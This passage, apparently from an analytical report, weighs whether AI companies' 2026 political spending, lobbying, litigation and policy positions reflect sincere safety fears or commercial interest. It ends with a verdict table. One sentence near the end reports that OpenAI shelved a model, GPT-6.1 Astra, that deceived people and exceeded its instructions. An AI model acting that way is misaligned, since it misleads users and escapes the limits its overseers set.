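| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one fairly close House race in Florida |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and other donors | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

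The AI industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the losing Republican, Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now sit in the House.

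The two networks' results follow party lines closely, so they don't show that voters chose safety money over industry money. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so a group that mostly opposed Republicans was bound to do well. In Florida, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First. Local votes on data centres, where the industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures, are clearer evidence of public opinion.

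### Whose money, and whose views?

Leading the Future's spending is awkward for OpenAI. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI praised New York's law as part of the foundation for a federal one. That same month, Leading the Future, a group funded by OpenAI's president, was spending millions to keep the law's co-author out of Congress.

OpenAI replied in a blog post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had announced a second $25 million from the couple (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. *How employees forced OpenAI's president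 to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages.

The reply is legally correct, and Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's choices. But he helped found OpenAI and helped provide the super PAC's initial funding, and the group's main aim, overriding state laws, was also OpenAI's most consistent request. His first donation supports the view that preemption matters to OpenAI's leaders for reasons beyond safety. His decision to stop giving is weak evidence against that view, because it followed pressure from staff.

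Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of its network. It justified the first gift by citing the dangers of misuse and of AI systems that act against their users' intentions (Anthropic, 2026). Axios (2026) reported that it justified the second by citing the growing power of models such as Mythos. Anthropic (2026) says the money can pay only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

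That restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios reported that Public First Action had raised over $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic's share was still $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money directly to a super PAC. In April, Anthropic formed an ordinary political committee, funded by employees, that can give money to candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

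Anthropic's spending fits its stated fears, since the laws Public First supports would bind Anthropic too. But the $40 million was only about two days' revenue at the rate Anthropic had reached by October 2025, and it bought allies in Congress and a reputation for responsibility. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's gifts with Brockman's and Andreessen's in a total of more than $180 million from a very small group of companies and people. That grouping is fair as a complaint about democracy, because a donor who sincerely fears a catastrophe can still have far more influence over the remedy than other citizens do.

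### OpenAI in Brussels and in court

In June 2023 TIME published documents that showed OpenAI lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation. The main one was a paper OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, when the EU was considering whether to classify general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would require transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, and that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use a model in risky ways. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such models as inherently high risk.

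OpenAI answered that officials had asked for its views, that it had commented on a draft which later changed a great deal, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It helps OpenAI's case that it wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman proposed licences to the Senate. Altman wanted licences only for models far more capable than GPT-3, and a company could consistently oppose strict rules for GPT-3 while wanting them for its successors.

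Altman's conduct in May 2023, when the debate had moved on to models like GPT-4, is harder to defend. A week after his Senate testimony, he said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. The whole episode is mild evidence of commercial motives, because OpenAI was most specific about regulation when it wanted less of it.

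In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill. The Midas Project, a watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, also received a subpoena.

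OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. Encode said it had no money from Musk. It was reasonable to ask a group that had entered the case about its funding, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a California safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

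Someone who fears AI can still treat opponents harshly, so the subpoenas are weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe. But the subpoenas do weaken the company's case for disclosure as a safeguard. Disclosure depends on small watchdogs to read what companies publish and complain when something is wrong, and a group with a few employees may stop doing so if it expects a legal bill.

Other companies' private work has also differed from their public positions. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than the framework it had published, and Google lobbied against parts of the AI Act before it signed the Code of Practice. Reporters and litigants have looked harder at OpenAI than at the others, so its longer list of private episodes doesn't prove that it behaves worse.

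### What experts mean by capture

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture regulation, then sorted the answers by channel. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people in the industry.

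The experts mostly worried that capture would leave the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using strict rules to burden its rivals, which is nearly the opposite. Both are possible, but a legislator who looks only for strict rules that burden rivals will miss the form of capture most of these experts feared.

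Seventeen interviews can show which channels knowledgeable people consider important, but not how much any company changed a law. The experts were also describing the industry rather than comparing OpenAI with Google. Still, two of the channels match later events. OpenAI set an agenda with a blueprint that limited a federal law to catastrophic risks, and Anthropic controlled information when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic had a safety reason for the redactions, and capture is hard to identify when the same act can protect both the public and the company.

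### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's largest visible sacrifice came from a dispute over how the military may use Claude. A month after winning its Pentagon contract in July 2025, the company offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It clearly wanted the government as a customer, but it also wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Because of that designation, companies that sell to the Pentagon may have to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic could lose more than one contract.

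The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November. These decisions concern what the government may do to a supplier, so they don't settle why Anthropic refused.

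The refusal fits the dangers Anthropic describes unusually well. Amodei fears that even democracies might use AI to seize or keep power, and a ban on mass surveillance would remove one of the main tools for doing so. He also argued in February 2026 that current models were too unreliable to be trusted with weapons without human control. His concern there was mistakes, a category of danger that every company's safety framework omits.

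The best rival explanation is that Anthropic was protecting its reputation. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the break, and many AI researchers prefer an employer that refuses such work. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, some of which also supply the Pentagon, and it could not have known beforehand that the public would take its side. Its plan to sell shares also gave it a reason to settle, because investors dislike a lawsuit against the government. Anthropic's choice seems about four times as likely if its fear was sincere than if it was not, which would move an observer from 50% to 80% confidence that it was. This estimate applies to Anthropic's fear of misuse by governments, and the choice is much weaker evidence of its motives on chips or audits.

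OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break and said the agreement contained similar limits. Altman later admitted that the timing looked opportunistic. Google and xAI also supplied the Pentagon.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and pause some training, which set it back against competitors. But a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a company that hopes to sell shares has reason to avoid a public failure. Google and xAI have made no comparable sacrifice that outsiders can see.

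Years before their companies approached the stock market, Altman, Amodei and Musk all warned that AI could end the world. Such warnings may impress investors by making the technology sound powerful, but their timing makes plans to sell shares a weaker explanation than they may seem. The passage on existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company can be sued for hiding serious risks from shareholders.

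### Verdicts on the main positions

Each verdict in the table depends on whether the company would probably have taken the position without fearing the danger. "Danger" means it probably would not have. "Interest" means it probably would have, and the danger doesn't explain the position's details well. "Both" means either motive could have been enough, or each explains part of the position. The last column gives the best argument for a different verdict.

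| Company | Position | Best explanation | Strongest case against the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An international inspectorate | Undecided | Altman revived the idea when Washington opposed it, and favoured it when talking to his own staff |
| OpenAI | Opposition to SB 1047 | Interest | It may sincerely have expected Congress to act |
| OpenAI | Federal preemption | Interest | It offered stricter federal rules as models became more dangerous |
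| OpenAI | Compulsory federal tests without a power to block | Both | The tests would leave it free to release anything, so interest may be enough |
| OpenAI | Agreed limits on superintelligence | Undecided | It had already paused training at a cost to itself |
| Anthropic | Disclosure laws | Both | It already did most of what they require, so support was cheap |
| Anthropic | Outside testing and a power to block | Both | Its June framework would let officials stop its own models, which interest explains poorly |
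| Anthropic | No preemption without a strong federal law, and no shield from lawsuits | Danger | Its October draft would have overridden important state powers |
| Anthropic | Chip export controls | Both | It gave up sales to Chinese-owned companies and risked offending Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Pacing | Undecided | It was ahead when it asked others to slow down, and its own 14-day wait costs little |
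| Anthropic | Limits on military use | Danger | The refusal won it customers and admirers |
| Google | Federal preemption and voluntary tests | Interest | Its researchers sincerely warned that early regulation could backfire |
| Google | No liability when users misuse a model | Interest | It often can't see how a business uses its models |
| Google | Lighter chip rules for cloud companies | Interest | Strict limits could push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers |
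| Google | Hassabis's standards body | Both | He had wanted international oversight since at least 2023, before Gemini fell behind |
| xAI | Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 | Danger | The bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which was ahead of xAI |
| xAI | Signing only the safety chapter of the EU code | Undecided | The copyright chapter threatened the secrecy of its training data |
| xAI | Lawsuits against California and Colorado | Interest | Musk seems to believe that political bias could make AI deadly |

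Preemption is the fairest comparison because three of the companies took a position on it. OpenAI and Google made similar requests and receive the same verdict. Anthropic was also willing in June 2025 to let a federal disclosure law replace state laws. That earlier offer would count as "both", since it would have given Anthropic one set of rules that it already largely followed.

The verdict on Anthropic's testing proposals is the least certain. It would be "danger" if it were based on the June framework alone. It changed because the October draft demanded proof of imminent harm, which protects the developer more than it protects anyone from an engineered virus. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more than the draft did, and a reader who accepts his account of how his staff came to write the draft should change the verdict back to "danger".

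Anthropic also gets more favourable verdicts partly because its business conflicts less with regulation. It doesn't give its best models away, rent out data centres or depend on advertising, so many of the rules it supports would cost Google or Meta more. Anyone judging whether Anthropic's leaders are more sincere than Google's should therefore give less weight to its overall record and more to the few occasions when the safe choice was also expensive.
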